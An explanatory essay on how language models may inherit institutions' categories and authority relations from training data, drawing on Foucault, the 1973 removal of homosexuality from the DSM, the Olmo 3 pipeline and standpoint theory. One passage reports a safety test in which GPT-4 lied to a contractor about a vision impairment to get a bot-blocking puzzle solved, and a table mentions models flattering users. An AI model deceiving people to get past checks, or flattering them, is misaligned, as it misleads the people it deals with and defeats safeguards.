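# Inherited categories and power structures in language model outputs, and how bias audits measure them

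## How institutions' text reaches a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, the training corpus. Newspapers, governments, universities, clinics, courts and online communities wrote much of that text for their own purposes. These institutions sort people into categories, treat some speakers as authorities, and leave unsaid much of what they expect their readers to agree on. Scholars who draw on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who argued that forms of knowledge and forms of power sustain each other, suspect that a model learns these habits along with the words. Whether it does depends first on how the institutions' text reaches the model.

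### From web pages to an assistant

A model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), an introduction for researchers, gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students". During training, the software compares these probabilities with the token the writer actually used. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is about 2.5 for a token given 8% and 4.6 for one given 1%. The software then adjusts the model's numerical parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

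Nobody has to label the corpus, because the correct answer at each position is whatever the writer put next. Accurately predicting a common prejudice therefore lowers the loss just as predicting a fact does. Barolo notes that patterns over-represented in the corpus become over-represented in the output.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists of this exercise. Most companies disclose little about their pretraining text, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published all the data behind its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step. The table lists the points at which someone selected text or wrote a rule. The figures in the last two rows come from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the Olmo 3 recipe.

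| Step | What people decide | What they did for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Which sites and files to gather | Took 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of public web pages; added PDFs from a crawl that started at academic sites and paper repositories |
| Rule-based filters | Which pages to throw out | Blocked spam and adult sites, set limits on length, symbols and repetition, kept only English; 38.8 billion documents remained |
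| De-duplication | How many copies to keep | Cut the web documents to 9.7 billion |
| Quality filter | What a good page looks like | Scored pages by their likeness to chosen examples; repeated the best up to seven times |
| Mixing | How much of each source and topic to use | Web pages 76.1%, academic documents 13.6%, code 6.9%, Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04% |
| Midtraining | Which skills to strengthen late in training | Added 100 billion tokens, over half of them synthetic |
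| Example answers | What a good reply looks like | 2.1 million examples |
| Preference judgements | Which of two replies is better | 150,000 pairs |

A quality filter turns an opinion about writing into a rule and applies it to billions of pages. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* that "high-quality" has no settled definition for this purpose. Developers usually pick some text they trust and train a small classifier to find more like it. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the trusted text was Wikipedia, two collections of books and a set of web pages called WebText. The classifier learned to distinguish these from unfiltered Common Crawl, and the filter let some low-scoring pages through at random. Wikipedia's role in filtering can therefore give it far more influence than its share of the corpus suggests. The choice of trusted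 text can also favor some social groups; a copy of the GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from wealthier areas.

The Olmo 3 team used different positive examples, which were chatbot conversations, instructions with model answers, and replies from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. More recently, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the company Reflection described a filter that begins with a handwritten prompt on how to judge a web page. A strong language model used the prompt to label several hundred thousand documents, and a small classifier trained on those labels scored the rest. Reflection sorted the pages into twenty tiers and kept the top nine, which held 45% of the web tokens.

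Reflection also compared two widely used public classifiers with its own judge on a sample of ordinary web pages. They scored 0.60 and 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reflection's classifier scored 0.95, which is unsurprising because it was trained using the same judge. The low scores show how much competent engineers can disagree about what makes a good page, but they do not prove the older classifiers wrong.

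Even the mix of topics depends on a human choice, though a less visible one, of which tests to use when selecting it. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixes and adopted the mix they expected to give the best results on a set of tests. That mix strongly favoured science, mathematics and software. When they changed the tests to stress question answering or coding, the preferred mix changed too.

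After pretraining, a model only continues text. It may well treat an instruction as the opening of a longer document and continue that document. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers, using the same next-token objective. Then annotators or another AI system compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. A few million examples are a small amount of data compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but they come last and shift the probabilities of everything the model produces. They also bring in the values of whoever wrote or ranked the answers.

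### One diagnosis, before and after 1973

Text can pass on categories, authority relations and assumptions as well as facts. Categories define which kinds of people and things exist. Authority relations determine whose statements count as knowledge and whose need support. Assumptions are what writers leave unsaid. All three appear in the history of homosexuality as a psychiatric diagnosis, and they did not all change at the same time.

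The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the official list of diagnoses in American psychiatry. Drescher (2015) recounts in *Out of DSM* that the Association classed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in the first edition (1952) and as a "sexual deviation" in the second (1968). In December 1973 its trustees voted to remove the diagnosis. Psychoanalysts who objected forced a referendum, and 58% of the 10,000 members who voted upheld the decision.

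The American Psychiatric Association's *Homosexuality and Sexual Orientation Disturbance* (1973) replaced the diagnosis of homosexuality with a narrower one, for people who were troubled by their attraction to their own sex or wished to change it. The new entry kept the old code number, 302.0, and the word "homosexuality" in brackets. A successor diagnosis stayed in the association's manual until 1987. According to *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*, the International Classification of Diseases dropped homosexuality itself only in its tenth edition, approved in 1990, and still retained a diagnosis for people who wished their orientation were different.

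Classifying homosexuality as a mental illness also gave others authority to judge homosexual people. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the 1973 proposal, observed that the label had placed the "burden of proof" on them to demonstrate their competence and stability. In its *Position Statement on Homosexuality and Civil Rights* (1973), the American Psychiatric Association rejected any such burden. The same relation of authority had also limited who could speak openly within the profession. At the Association's 1972 meeting, John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, addressed his colleagues in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he feared for his career.

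All this rested on the assumption that heterosexuality is the standard from which other conduct departs, and that assumption remained after the vote. The new entry was still listed under the heading "Sexual deviations", whose definition referred to "normal sexual objects". According to a footnote, the heading's wording no longer fitted the change in thinking, but nobody had made specific recommendations for altering it. In *The diagnostic status of homosexuality in DSM-III* (1981), Spitzer argued that the real issue was a value judgement about heterosexuality.

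If a developer trained a model on clinical text from before and after 1973, the earlier text would include manuals and case reports that treat the disorder as fact. The later text would include the revised entry, decades of research that does not use the diagnosis, and many accounts of the change. The two bodies of text do not divide neatly by date. Editors of one journal attached a statement of concern to a 1974 paper on the "behavioral treatment" of a boy's "deviant sex-role behaviors", but did not retract it. Their decision relied partly on the view that psychiatry still considered such behaviour pathological at the time. *The weight of harm*, a reply, disputes this view, citing the 1973 vote.

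The publisher's website puts the American Psychiatric Association's *DSM II (6th Printing Change)* (1973) behind a paywall, with only a one-sentence summary available for free. The Olmo 3 crawler for PDFs does not bypass paywalls, so it would get only that sentence from such a page, although free copies of the document exist elsewhere. The Olmo 3 team also removed PDFs that tie medical details to a particular person, unless the document was of a type meant for publication. This rule protects patients, but it also lets in clinicians' articles about them while excluding the patients' own files and papers.

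A large model trained on recent web text very probably learns that the later text corrected the earlier, because so many writers describe the correction, even though next-word prediction doesn't mark it. The model's output still depends on the prompt. A question in today's terms is likely to get today's answer, but at least before post-training, an opening in the style of a 1960s case report is likely to be continued as a writer of that time would have continued it.

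It is therefore necessary to distinguish between mentioning, endorsing and reproducing a category. The sentence "homosexuality was a diagnosis until 1973" mentions the category. "Homosexuality is a disorder" endorses it. An output reproduces the category when it sorts people by it without asserting anything, for instance when a model drafts a clinic's intake form and puts sexual orientation among the symptoms. Counting words will not separate these cases. Spitzer's own proposal lists vegetarianism, celibacy and racism as conditions to add to the manual, in order to show the absurdity of treating every failure to function "optimally" as a disorder. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between what a system does in producing certain words and the effects of those words in the world, and they locate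 the harm in the effects.

### Harms, audits and rival explanations

Researchers commonly divide the harms at stake into two groups, which *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) sets out. Harms of allocation occur when a system distributes resources, opportunities or burdens unfairly, for example when it helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Harms of representation occur when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, or leaves it out. The diagnosis shows how a harm of representation can lead to a harm of allocation. It portrayed people as ill, and employers and licensing bodies could then cite the illness as a reason to reject them.

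A bias audit is a structured test of whether a system treats or portrays groups differently. An auditor might submit the same job application many times, changing only the applicant's name, and compare the scores. An auditor might also ask for hundreds of short stories and record which characters are doctors and which are nurses. The system's maker or an outsider can run an audit, and some places require one by law.

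An audit of this kind can find a pattern without finding its cause. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, list seven places where harm can enter a machine-learning system, from data collection to use of the finished product. For the claim that models inherit institutions' categories, the main possible explanations of a pattern are that an institution imposed it, that it reflects how the world was, or that developers added it later.

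Drescher's history gives good reason to think, for example, that psychiatry created much of the association between homosexuality and mental disturbance. Clinicians wrote about the patients who came to them for treatment, and some theorists relied on prisoners. Alfred Kinsey, by contrast, surveyed thousands of people who were not psychiatric patients and found homosexuality far more common than psychiatrists supposed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared the test results of 30 gay men with those of 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. A corpus of clinical papers from those years would still have contained the association thousands of times, and adding more such papers would only have strengthened it.

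Yet part of the pattern was accurate. Spitzer wrote in 1973 that a significant proportion of homosexual people were unhappy with their orientation, and a model that learned this from the text of the period would have learned something true about the period. His colleagues disagreed about the cause of the unhappiness. Some blamed inner conflict, others blamed social pressure that people had absorbed, and gay activists held that the diagnosis itself was a major source of the stigma. If the activists were right, the institution had helped cause the unhappiness that its text then accurately described. Counting words in the corpus cannot show whether this happened, which takes evidence from outside the text, of the kind Hooker collected.

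Developers' additions are easier to isolate, though not entirely. When an assistant answers "no" to the question of whether homosexuality is an illness, the answer may come from text written since 1973 or from the preferences of the people who ranked its replies. Comparing the model with its version from before post-training would help to show which. But the earlier version also reflects developers' choices, because they filtered the corpus before training began. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces harms of representation separately to pretraining text, quality filters and post-training. In its account, filters can favour what outsiders write about a group over what its members write, and post-training can lead the model to portray the group's members as all alike.

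## Foucault's account of knowledge and power, applied to language models

A filter that keeps what outsiders write about a group and drops what its members write helps determine who gets to describe that group. Michel Foucault (1926–1984) studied questions of this kind for most of his career, in histories of madness, medicine, punishment and sexuality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003), he looked for what might be accidental in things that seem necessary, above all in the sciences that study human beings, reversing Immanuel Kant's search for what is necessary in things that seem accidental. Foucault died decades before the first large language model, so applying his ideas to one takes several steps, some safer than others.

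### Rules for what people can say

A discourse, in Foucault's sense, is a body of statements that share rules about who can say what, and on which subjects. These rules go beyond grammar and logic, and speakers mostly follow them without noticing. Foucault's *History of Madness* (1961) gives the standard example. In the Renaissance, Europeans could write of the mad as people in touch with mysterious cosmic forces. In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries they wrote of madness as a renunciation of reason, and in the nineteenth as a mental illness for doctors to treat. Doctors could by then disagree about its causes and cures, but they took for granted that it was an illness.

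Foucault called the study of such rules archaeology and set out its method in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969). The book's central term is the archive, which he defined as "the law of what can be said" (quoted in SparkNotes' *Part III*, a study guide), not as a store of papers. He placed the archive between a language, which is a finite set of rules that permits an endless number of sentences, and a corpus, which is the sentences people happened to produce and somebody kept. The archive explains why, out of everything the grammar permits, certain statements appeared, and why people went on using some and forgot others. His example is nineteenth-century psychiatry. Families, employers and courts noticed conduct they found strange, and doctors had the authority to pronounce it an illness and used a classification scheme to decide which illness it was.

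In his opening lecture at the Collège de France in 1970, Foucault proposed that every society controls and selects its discourse through a number of procedures. The Collège de France's *The Order of Discourse* notes that he divided them into external and internal ones. External procedures include forbidding topics and refusing to take a mad person's words seriously. Internal procedures work inside a field, as when a scientific discipline settles which propositions its members will consider before they judge any of them true or false. Foucault's example is Gregor Mendel, who was right about heredity but whom the biologists of his time ignored because he used methods and described objects that had no place in their biology.

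The author's name is another internal control. In "What Is an Author?" (1969), Foucault treated the author as a function that some texts have and others lack. Duman, van Heerden and Bas (2026), in *The question of AI authorship*, quote his definition, a "characteristic of the mode of existence, circulation, and functioning of certain discourses". That is, readers use an author's name to decide how to treat a text. A private letter has a signatory and a contract has a guarantor, but neither has an author. Foucault argued that the function has also moved between kinds of writing. Medieval readers accepted a medical claim because it carried the name of Hippocrates or Pliny, while stories circulated without names. By the eighteenth century, readers expected a literary work to have an author, and they judged a scientific claim by its place in a body of tested knowledge.

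### Examinations, norms and the apparatus

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault turned from statements to institutions. The book describes how European states went from torturing criminals to imprisoning them. Foucault accepted that some of this was enlightened reform, but he argued that it also made control more effective. He identified three techniques of control: observation from above, judgement against a norm, and the examination, which combines the other two. For example, the Brothers of the Christian Schools, a French religious order, wanted to examine pupils every day of the week. An examination shows what pupils know and also makes them study. Teachers keep the results on file, and once they have many files they can calculate averages and judge the next pupil by them.

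Foucault called this process normalisation. A law sorts acts into allowed and forbidden, whereas a norm ranks people by their distance from a standard and gives institutions a reason to move them closer to it.

The examination is also his clearest example of power/knowledge, the thesis that forms of knowledge and forms of power produce and sustain each other. Foucault thought the two were tied much more closely, at least where the knowledge is about human beings, than in the saying "knowledge is power", which treats knowledge as a tool. Early in the nineteenth century, courts began to ask what kind of person the accused was, as well as what the person had done, and they needed a new expert, the criminal psychiatrist, to answer. Psychiatrists then built up a body of knowledge about "dangerous individuals" by studying people whom the courts and prisons supplied. In this account, power creates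 categories and habits as well as forbidding things. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault argued that the Victorians talked about sex more than their ancestors had, and that doctors invented new types of person as they discussed it.

Foucault calls an arrangement of this kind a *dispositif*, usually translated as "apparatus". It includes texts, rules, buildings, institutions and devices, and the relations among them. The prison system is an example. Its architecture, timetables, case files and criminology were developed by different people for various, often harmless purposes, and came to work together without a central planner.

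Historians have doubted much of this. In *Foucault at 100*, the historian Steven Mintz recalls that his mentor David Brion Davis thought Foucault brilliant but thin, and often late to problems that others had studied more carefully. Lawrence Stone complained that Foucault reduced history to controllers and controlled. Applying Foucault to language models raises the same doubts, but it requires only a weaker claim than his, that institutions have rules about who may speak with authority and that their texts carry traces of those rules. The history of one diagnosis in American psychiatry supports this weaker claim.

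### From a corpus to a system of rules

Foucault used "archive" to mean the rules that govern what can be said, not a collection of documents, so a training corpus is not an archive in his sense. What a model learns from the corpus may be closer to one. In training, the model learns regularities that help it predict the next token. It can therefore write a case report about a patient nobody has described, with the usual order, tone and division of roles. Something in the model's parameters works more like a rule for producing case reports than like a copy of one.

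A language model assigns a probability to every continuation of a text. These probabilities bear on Foucault's question of why one statement appeared rather than another, but a statement can be improbable for different reasons. The probability that a text takes up a topic *t* and makes a statement *s* about it is P(*t*) × P(*s* | *t*), where the last term is the probability of the statement once the topic has come up. A sentence about Mongolian tax law is improbable mainly because P(*t*) is small. Exclusion would appear as a small P(*s* | *t*) on a common topic, but that term may also be small simply because the statement is false. Probabilities alone cannot distinguish an error that experts rightly avoid from a truth that they disregard, as biologists of Mendel's time disregarded his work on heredity.

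Authority relations are easier to see in text. Suppose clinical writers usually write that doctors "find" things and patients "claim" them. A model trained on their reports will learn this difference because it helps with prediction, and will apply it to doctors and patients who are not in the corpus.

Lakel (2025), in *From LLM to LDM*, makes the fullest case for this reading and proposes renaming large language models "large discourse models". He argues against the view that these systems are "stochastic parrots", which handle the form of language without access to meaning. He concedes that they do not understand as people do, but objects that the parrot view misdescribes the corpus. In his account, every document carries traces of the world it refers to, the writer's body and mind, and the rules of discourse the writer worked under. A model has contact with the world and the writer's mind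 only through documents, but it learns the rules of discourse directly, because they are regularities of documents. Lakel therefore wants evaluators to examine how models handle genres, speaking positions, framings and norms, instead of treating linguistic skill as the main question.

He goes too far when he calls the corpus a "structurally faithful encoding" of how a civilisation sees the world. The Olmo 3 team kept less than 4% of the web documents they collected. Much of the rest was spam or duplication, but the team's own rules decided what remained. Foucault would have expected this. In the introduction to *The Archaeology of Knowledge and the Discourse on Language*, Foucault (1972) lists building a corpus and the "principle of choice" behind it among the historian's main problems, and a quality filter is one such principle.

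A web corpus mixes many discourses, whereas Foucault's rules belong to a particular field in a particular period. He also distrusted ready-made units, and suggested that even a single printed volume has only a "weak, accessory unity" (Foucault, 1969). It is more plausible that a large model has learned the rules of many discourses than the rules of one, and that the prompt selects among them. This fits the expectation that a model will continue a 1960s-style opening in the same style.

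A harder problem for comparing a language model to Foucault's archive is that the archive also governs what people do with statements. A model can learn from text that judges listen to psychiatrists, but nothing it learns gives its own sentences standing in court. Institutions such as hospitals and employers give the model's output authority when they act on it. The comparison therefore holds for patterns in text, but not for the authority that institutions give to text.

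Language models might improve on Foucault's method in one respect. He thought that people cannot properly describe the archive of their own time because they speak under its rules. Researchers can at least change a corpus, train a second model on it and compare the two models, though they will still interpret the difference under the rules of their own time.

Lakel's abstract announces five testable hypotheses, and his text sets out four. The right-hand column below adds what would count against each.

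| Lakel's hypothesis | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| P1: Writing with AI shifts the mix of genres, speaking positions and framings towards sameness, in proportion to how widely people adopt it | Variety holds steady or grows as adoption rises |
| P2: AI has measurable effects on how individuals, organisations and the public establish what is true | No effect of any kind; Lakel predicts no direction |
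| P3: AI speeds up step-by-step research but may hold back work that changes a field's basic ideas | Equal gains in both |
| P4: AI systematically favours the discourses that dominate the training corpus | Outputs do not lean towards what dominates the corpus |

Lakel reports no results of his own. P1, P2 and P3 mostly concern what happens to people and institutions once they use the systems, while P4 bears directly on inheritance. He supports P4 with an evaluation covering 107 countries, in which the models' cultural values resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. That evaluation cannot separate the influence of the training text from that of the people who wrote and ranked example answers. Lakel recognises the difficulty for commercial systems, whose makers do not disclose their training text, and recommends starting with open models such as Olmo.

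### Models as apparatus, subject and pupil

Other writers start from power/knowledge rather than the archive. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, call language models a new apparatus of power-knowledge. They argue that a model's answers reflect how the training text distributes authority. In their account, answers reflect the scientific consensus because peer-reviewed text dominates, and the Western mainstream because English and Western text dominates. Formally published sources also crowd out oral traditions. They criticize "AI literacy" courses for leaving this out. They examined four AI literacy frameworks, including those of UNESCO and the US Department of Labor, and found that each trains people to be careful consumers of AI output, but none substantively addresses the politics of training data.

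Their mechanism needs one correction, because peer-reviewed text does not dominate every large corpus by volume. In the Olmo 3 mix, web pages far outweigh academic documents. If models nevertheless defer to science, the deference probably comes from ordinary web pages that cite studies as proof, filters that select educational text, and raters who reward answers in line with expert opinion. Adding more forum posts to a corpus would therefore do little to reduce that deference if their writers also defer to experts.

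Torkestani and Mansouri (2025), in *Will Power Return to the Clouds?*, compare AI and platform companies with the Catholic Church in the trial of Galileo. They find centralised gatekeeping, appeals to lofty principles and the exclusion of marginal voices in both. The comparison is not very Foucauldian, because the Church forbade a doctrine and threatened the man who taught it, while Foucault's original contribution was to describe power that works without a ban, through files, norms and people's own efforts to meet those norms. Lagdameo (2025), in *Digital Governmentality*, is closer to Foucault in arguing that chatbots steer users' conduct and shape what counts as true or relevant while appearing neutral.

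In his discussion of the author function, Foucault imagined a culture in which texts would circulate anonymously and readers would no longer ask who was speaking. Duman and colleagues apply this question to AI text and leave it open, though they note a consensus among publishers that a model cannot be an author because nobody can hold it responsible. When a chatbot describes a disorder, the user cannot tell whether the description draws more on a diagnostic manual, a patients' forum or a company's instructions to its raters. The answer may sound as confident as the manual but lack the name and date that a reader could use to discount it. Readers may then trust the answer as they trust anonymous scientific knowledge, though it has not passed the tests that earned that trust.

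In *ChatGPT*, D'Amato (2024) asks whether the chatbot is a subject in Foucault's sense, meaning someone who speaks and acts within relations of power, and who can also resist them and reshape himself or herself. He concludes that ChatGPT speaks and can act, but does not resist or reshape itself. Its views of what exists, what counts as knowledge and what is valuable come from its text and training and stay fixed. He adds that models have a built-in norm in favour of whatever is frequent. His best evidence concerns the gap between the values a model states and those it acts on. In a safety test, GPT-4 told a contractor that it had a vision impairment so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, yet ChatGPT, when asked about the incident, called such a lie "generally unethical". D'Amato also points out that the chatbot's disclaimers about being only a language model came from its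 trainers and not from the corpus. Its training thus taught it to deny being a subject, whereas disciplinary power, as Foucault described it, makes people into subjects of a certain kind.

D'Amato was writing about the systems of 2023. Models now work as agents on long tasks and revise their plans as they go, so "fixed" describes their parameters between updates better than their behaviour. His conclusion is still useful for bias research. If the model is not a subject, the power relations to study are those among the people around it, including the people who wrote the corpus, the developers, the people the outputs describe, and the data workers whose conditions fieldwork has begun to document.

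Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are much like school examinations. Every model gets the same questions, is ranked against the others by its score, and has its results entered in a public record. Some benchmarks are exams written for people, such as those for admission to American universities or to the bar. Foucault summed up this form of power as "supervision, control, correction", and developers use scores to correct their models. The Olmo 3 team used tests to choose the mix of topics in their corpus, which tilted it towards science, mathematics and software. The tests set the standard for a good model and then helped to produce one, which is close to what Foucault meant by the unity of knowing and controlling.

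Foucault cared about school examinations mainly because they lead pupils to watch themselves and to think of themselves as good or bad at arithmetic. Benchmark scores don't show that a model undergoes anything comparable, which limits the comparison between benchmarks and examinations. Benchmarks are more likely to normalise developers, who learn to want what the tests reward. Post-training resembles school even less, because it adjusts a model continuously through feedback and has no syllabus or final grade. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze thought that such constant adjustment was replacing the enclosed institutions Foucault described, and his essay on "societies of control" may describe post-training better than *Discipline and Punish* does.

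### What the theory adds to "models copy their data"

Engineers have a simpler explanation for the inherited categories and power structures in model outputs, which is that models reproduce patterns in their training text. If that explanation is complete, Foucault's account adds only new terms for describing the same thing.

A sampling setting is enough to turn a majority pattern into something like D'Amato's norm in favour of the frequent. Suppose that after some phrase the corpus continues with "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30%, and that a model has learned these probabilities exactly. If the software samples from them unchanged, the output will also be 70% "he". Developers often lower a setting called temperature, *T*, to make output more predictable. The software then raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 0.5 it squares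 them, and the share of "he" becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If it always picks the most likely word, the share is 100%. A Foucauldian claim about normalisation therefore needs evidence of an excess over the corpus share that remains at *T* = 1.

A better version of the engineers' account holds that models learn whatever regularities help prediction and apply them to new cases. This already explains why a model can extend a clinic's way of sorting people to patients absent from its training text. Foucault can add a view about which regularities matter. They should follow institutional position as well as topic, and include things that opponents share.

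Krarup (2021) argues that Foucault's archaeology looks for the conditions under which contradictory statements can exist side by side. For example, in 1974 the American Psychiatric Association held a referendum on its trustees' decision to remove homosexuality as a diagnosis. Psychoanalysts and reformers disagreed about whether homosexuality was a disorder, but both took part in the vote. The ballot had no option for people who denied that psychiatrists should decide the question. If language models learn rules of this kind, a model that argues both sides of such a dispute should use the same categories to reach opposite conclusions. It should also omit positions outside the dispute more often than its training corpus does, whereas a model that simply copied the corpus would include them at the same rate.

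Few of the papers that apply Foucault to models derive anything so specific. Mintz complains that Foucault's method became a formula, in which scholars identify a discourse and its institution, expose the norm and show how knowledge reinforces power. That criticism fits some of this literature. Lund and Teel, like Torkestani and Mansouri, would probably have reached the same conclusion whatever the chatbot answered, so their papers do not test the theory, though they may still be right.

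### Which inherited categories are wrong

Medical institutions created both blood groups and "sexual deviation" as categories, and a language model may inherit either. Knowing where the categories came from is not enough to decide which to keep. Lund and Teel write that "all knowledge systems are selective, and selectivity is always a form of power". By that definition, a guide to edible mushrooms would also exercise power, so calling a knowledge system a form of power would not show that anything is wrong with it.

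Philosophers raised this difficulty long before language models. Jürgen Habermas, as Mintz explains, argued that Foucault undermined himself. Foucault's books plainly condemn the asylum and the prison, but he had no grounds for this if power always shapes truth and nobody can stand outside power to judge an institution. Habermas called this "cryptonormativism", a hidden reliance on ideals of freedom that the theory does not justify. Nancy Fraser, an American philosopher, had made a similar objection in 1981. She argued that Foucault calls for resistance to domination but never explains why struggle is better than submission.

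Foucault's defenders answer that showing a category has a contingent history removes one defence of it, that this is simply how things are, so anyone who wants to keep the category must find a better defence. Another answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from his later lectures, is that governing people involves giving them reasons, and the governed can always question those reasons without a complete moral theory. Foucault said in a 1983 interview that his point was not that everything is bad but that everything is dangerous. These answers are enough for a critic who wants to open an argument, but an auditor who has measured a difference between groups and must decide whether to report it as a harm needs a norm from outside Foucault's work, such as equal treatment under discrimination law or accuracy about the people described.

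Another objection, from realists about science, is that nobody can check most of what they believe, so people often do best to defer to those with a good record of being right. A model that gives a clinical trial more weight than an anonymous post about the dose of a heart drug has learned a valuable form of deference to authority. Foucault, who asked what else authorities do besides being right, was less hostile to such deference than some of his followers were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he muted his social criticism in *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963) because clinical medicine, unlike psychiatry, has a substantial core of objective truth.

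Realists and Foucauldians would read the end of the homosexuality diagnosis differently. A realist can point to Evelyn Hooker's study, which corrected the experts by their own methods. A Foucauldian can reply that the profession took more than a decade after her study to act, that activists had been protesting in the meantime, and that the psychiatrist John Fryer had felt able to speak only in disguise. Both descriptions are accurate. The two sides disagree about whether deference follows reliability or rank. Researchers can try to test this in a language model by holding the evidence for a claim constant while changing the speaker, then holding the speaker constant while changing the evidence. If the model responds mainly to evidence, that supports the realist.

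The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that Foucault's account of classification misses how people respond to being classified. Classifying people changes them, and they may then accept, reject or reorganise the classification until the category changes too. Hacking called this a looping effect. A diagnosis can bring stigma, but it can also explain years of confusion, secure support or bring people together. Edward Said, who had used Foucault's methods to study European writing about "the Orient", similarly came to worry that they leave too little room for the people described to answer back.

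In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault anticipated part of Hacking's account of how categories and the people they describe change each other. He noted that homosexual people began to speak up for themselves in the same medical vocabulary that had disqualified them. Hacking's account is more useful for thinking about models because it follows this loop over time. A corpus records the loop up to a certain date, and the model's parameters then stay fixed until the next training run, while people go on revising their names for themselves. A filter that blocks a word as an insult also blocks its use by people who have reclaimed it. When model output reaches the web and enters later corpora, it can strengthen a category without any response from the people in it.

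### Claims for the evidence to test

Arguments about power in general will not settle whether any of this happens in an actual model. The theory does, however, yield some claims that observation could support or undermine:

1. Quality filters keep what institutions write about a group more readily than what its members write on the same subject.
2. Changing the share of an institution's text in the corpus changes a model's categories and authority relations, even if the facts reported stay the same.
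3. A model gives a claim more credit when the speaker ranks highly in an institution, even if the evidence and the speaker's record of accuracy do not differ.
4. A model treats the commonest kind of person as the unmarked standard, and at a temperature of 1 produces that kind more often than the corpus does.
5. When a model argues both sides of a dispute, both sides use the same categories, and positions outside the dispute appear less often than in the corpus.
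6. Post-training that stops a model from endorsing a category leaves it sorting people by that category in new tasks.

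## Other critical accounts: standpoint, classification, language ideology and colonial knowledge

Foucault said little about who is best placed to notice that a category is wrong, or about how a category can survive after people stop believing in it. Feminist philosophers, historians of record-keeping, sociolinguists and critics of empire have worked on these questions, some building on Foucault and some arguing against him. Their accounts lead to different expectations about what a language model inherits.

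### Standpoint theory

Standpoint theory holds that people's place in society affects what they can easily know, and that those at the bottom of a hierarchy can often see what those at the top take for granted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces it to Marxist feminists of the 1970s. Harding's *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993) borrows an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, in which women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which frees men in ruling groups for abstract work. The better the women do this work, the less those men recognise it as work, and some biologists went on to describe it as part of women's nature. A researcher who starts from women's lives will ask instead who assigned them this work and how the economy depends on it.

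Harding argues that the usual methods of science only catch values on which researchers differ. Applying those methods more carefully, which many scientists believed would remove sexism from research, therefore misses assumptions that everyone in a field shares. Nobody challenges these assumptions, and they work as evidence at every stage, from the choice of problem to the reading of results. Her remedy is "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to study themselves and their community as critically as they study their subject. She wants them to start from the lives of people whom that community has pushed aside, and calls this starting point necessary but not sufficient. The answers may lie elsewhere, for instance in the conduct of policymakers. She also holds that men can and should do such research.

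Her argument applies to the people who label text for AI companies. Developers often judge the quality of labels by how often the raters agree, but raters can agree because they all make the same assumption rather than because they are right.

In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) gave the false claim to neutrality its best-known name, the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Her examples include *National Geographic*'s colour pictures of the outer planets, which the magazine presented as direct views although technicians had assembled them from digital signals. Haraway counted relativism as another version of the god trick, because a relativist who treats every position as equal also avoids saying where he or she stands. She also warned against romanticising the oppressed, whose views need the same critical examination as anyone else's.

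On this account, a model inherits the viewpoint of the people who wrote most of its training text and presents it as fact. One could test this by asking both ordinary raters and the people described in a model's outputs to look for errors in those outputs. If the people described found no errors that the raters had missed, Harding's argument would be much weaker here. A third party would have to be able to check the errors, because otherwise any disagreement between the groups would count as support for the theory.

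### From bias to positionality

Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, apply standpoint theory to language models. They point out that bias means deviation from a standard. Discrimination law can supply that standard in hiring or lending, but nothing comparable exists for a story or a summary of a political quarrel. Researchers often leave the standard unstated. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on AI bias and found that 82% gave no working definition of the word. Murray-Rust and colleagues propose asking instead about positionality, the social and historical position from which something is said. Their example is an online service that requires real names. Even if engineers made enforcement equally accurate for every group, the rule would still reflect a position on what a real name is and who decides.

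They use the word because people respond to chatbots as if to a speaker, and often believe them more than they should. They don't claim that a model is a person or has lived experience. They describe a model's position as laminar, or built up in layers. At each layer they distinguish the makers' position, the position the makers intend the system to have, and the position it takes in use. The table gives examples for the five layers above the world's texts.

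| Layer | Who makes it | What they intend | What can happen in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | People who run crawlers and write filters | Rules on what to include | A filter against harmful text also removes a dialect |
| Tuning | Raters and safety teams | Preferred answers and a written constitution | The model flatters users or departs from its constitution |
| System prompt | Product teams and business clients | An identity, values and a style, in instructions users rarely see | The model's earlier leanings persist beneath its assigned character |
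| Application | Interface designers and specialists | Cues about how far to trust the answer | A confident tone makes users rely on it more, whether or not it is accurate |
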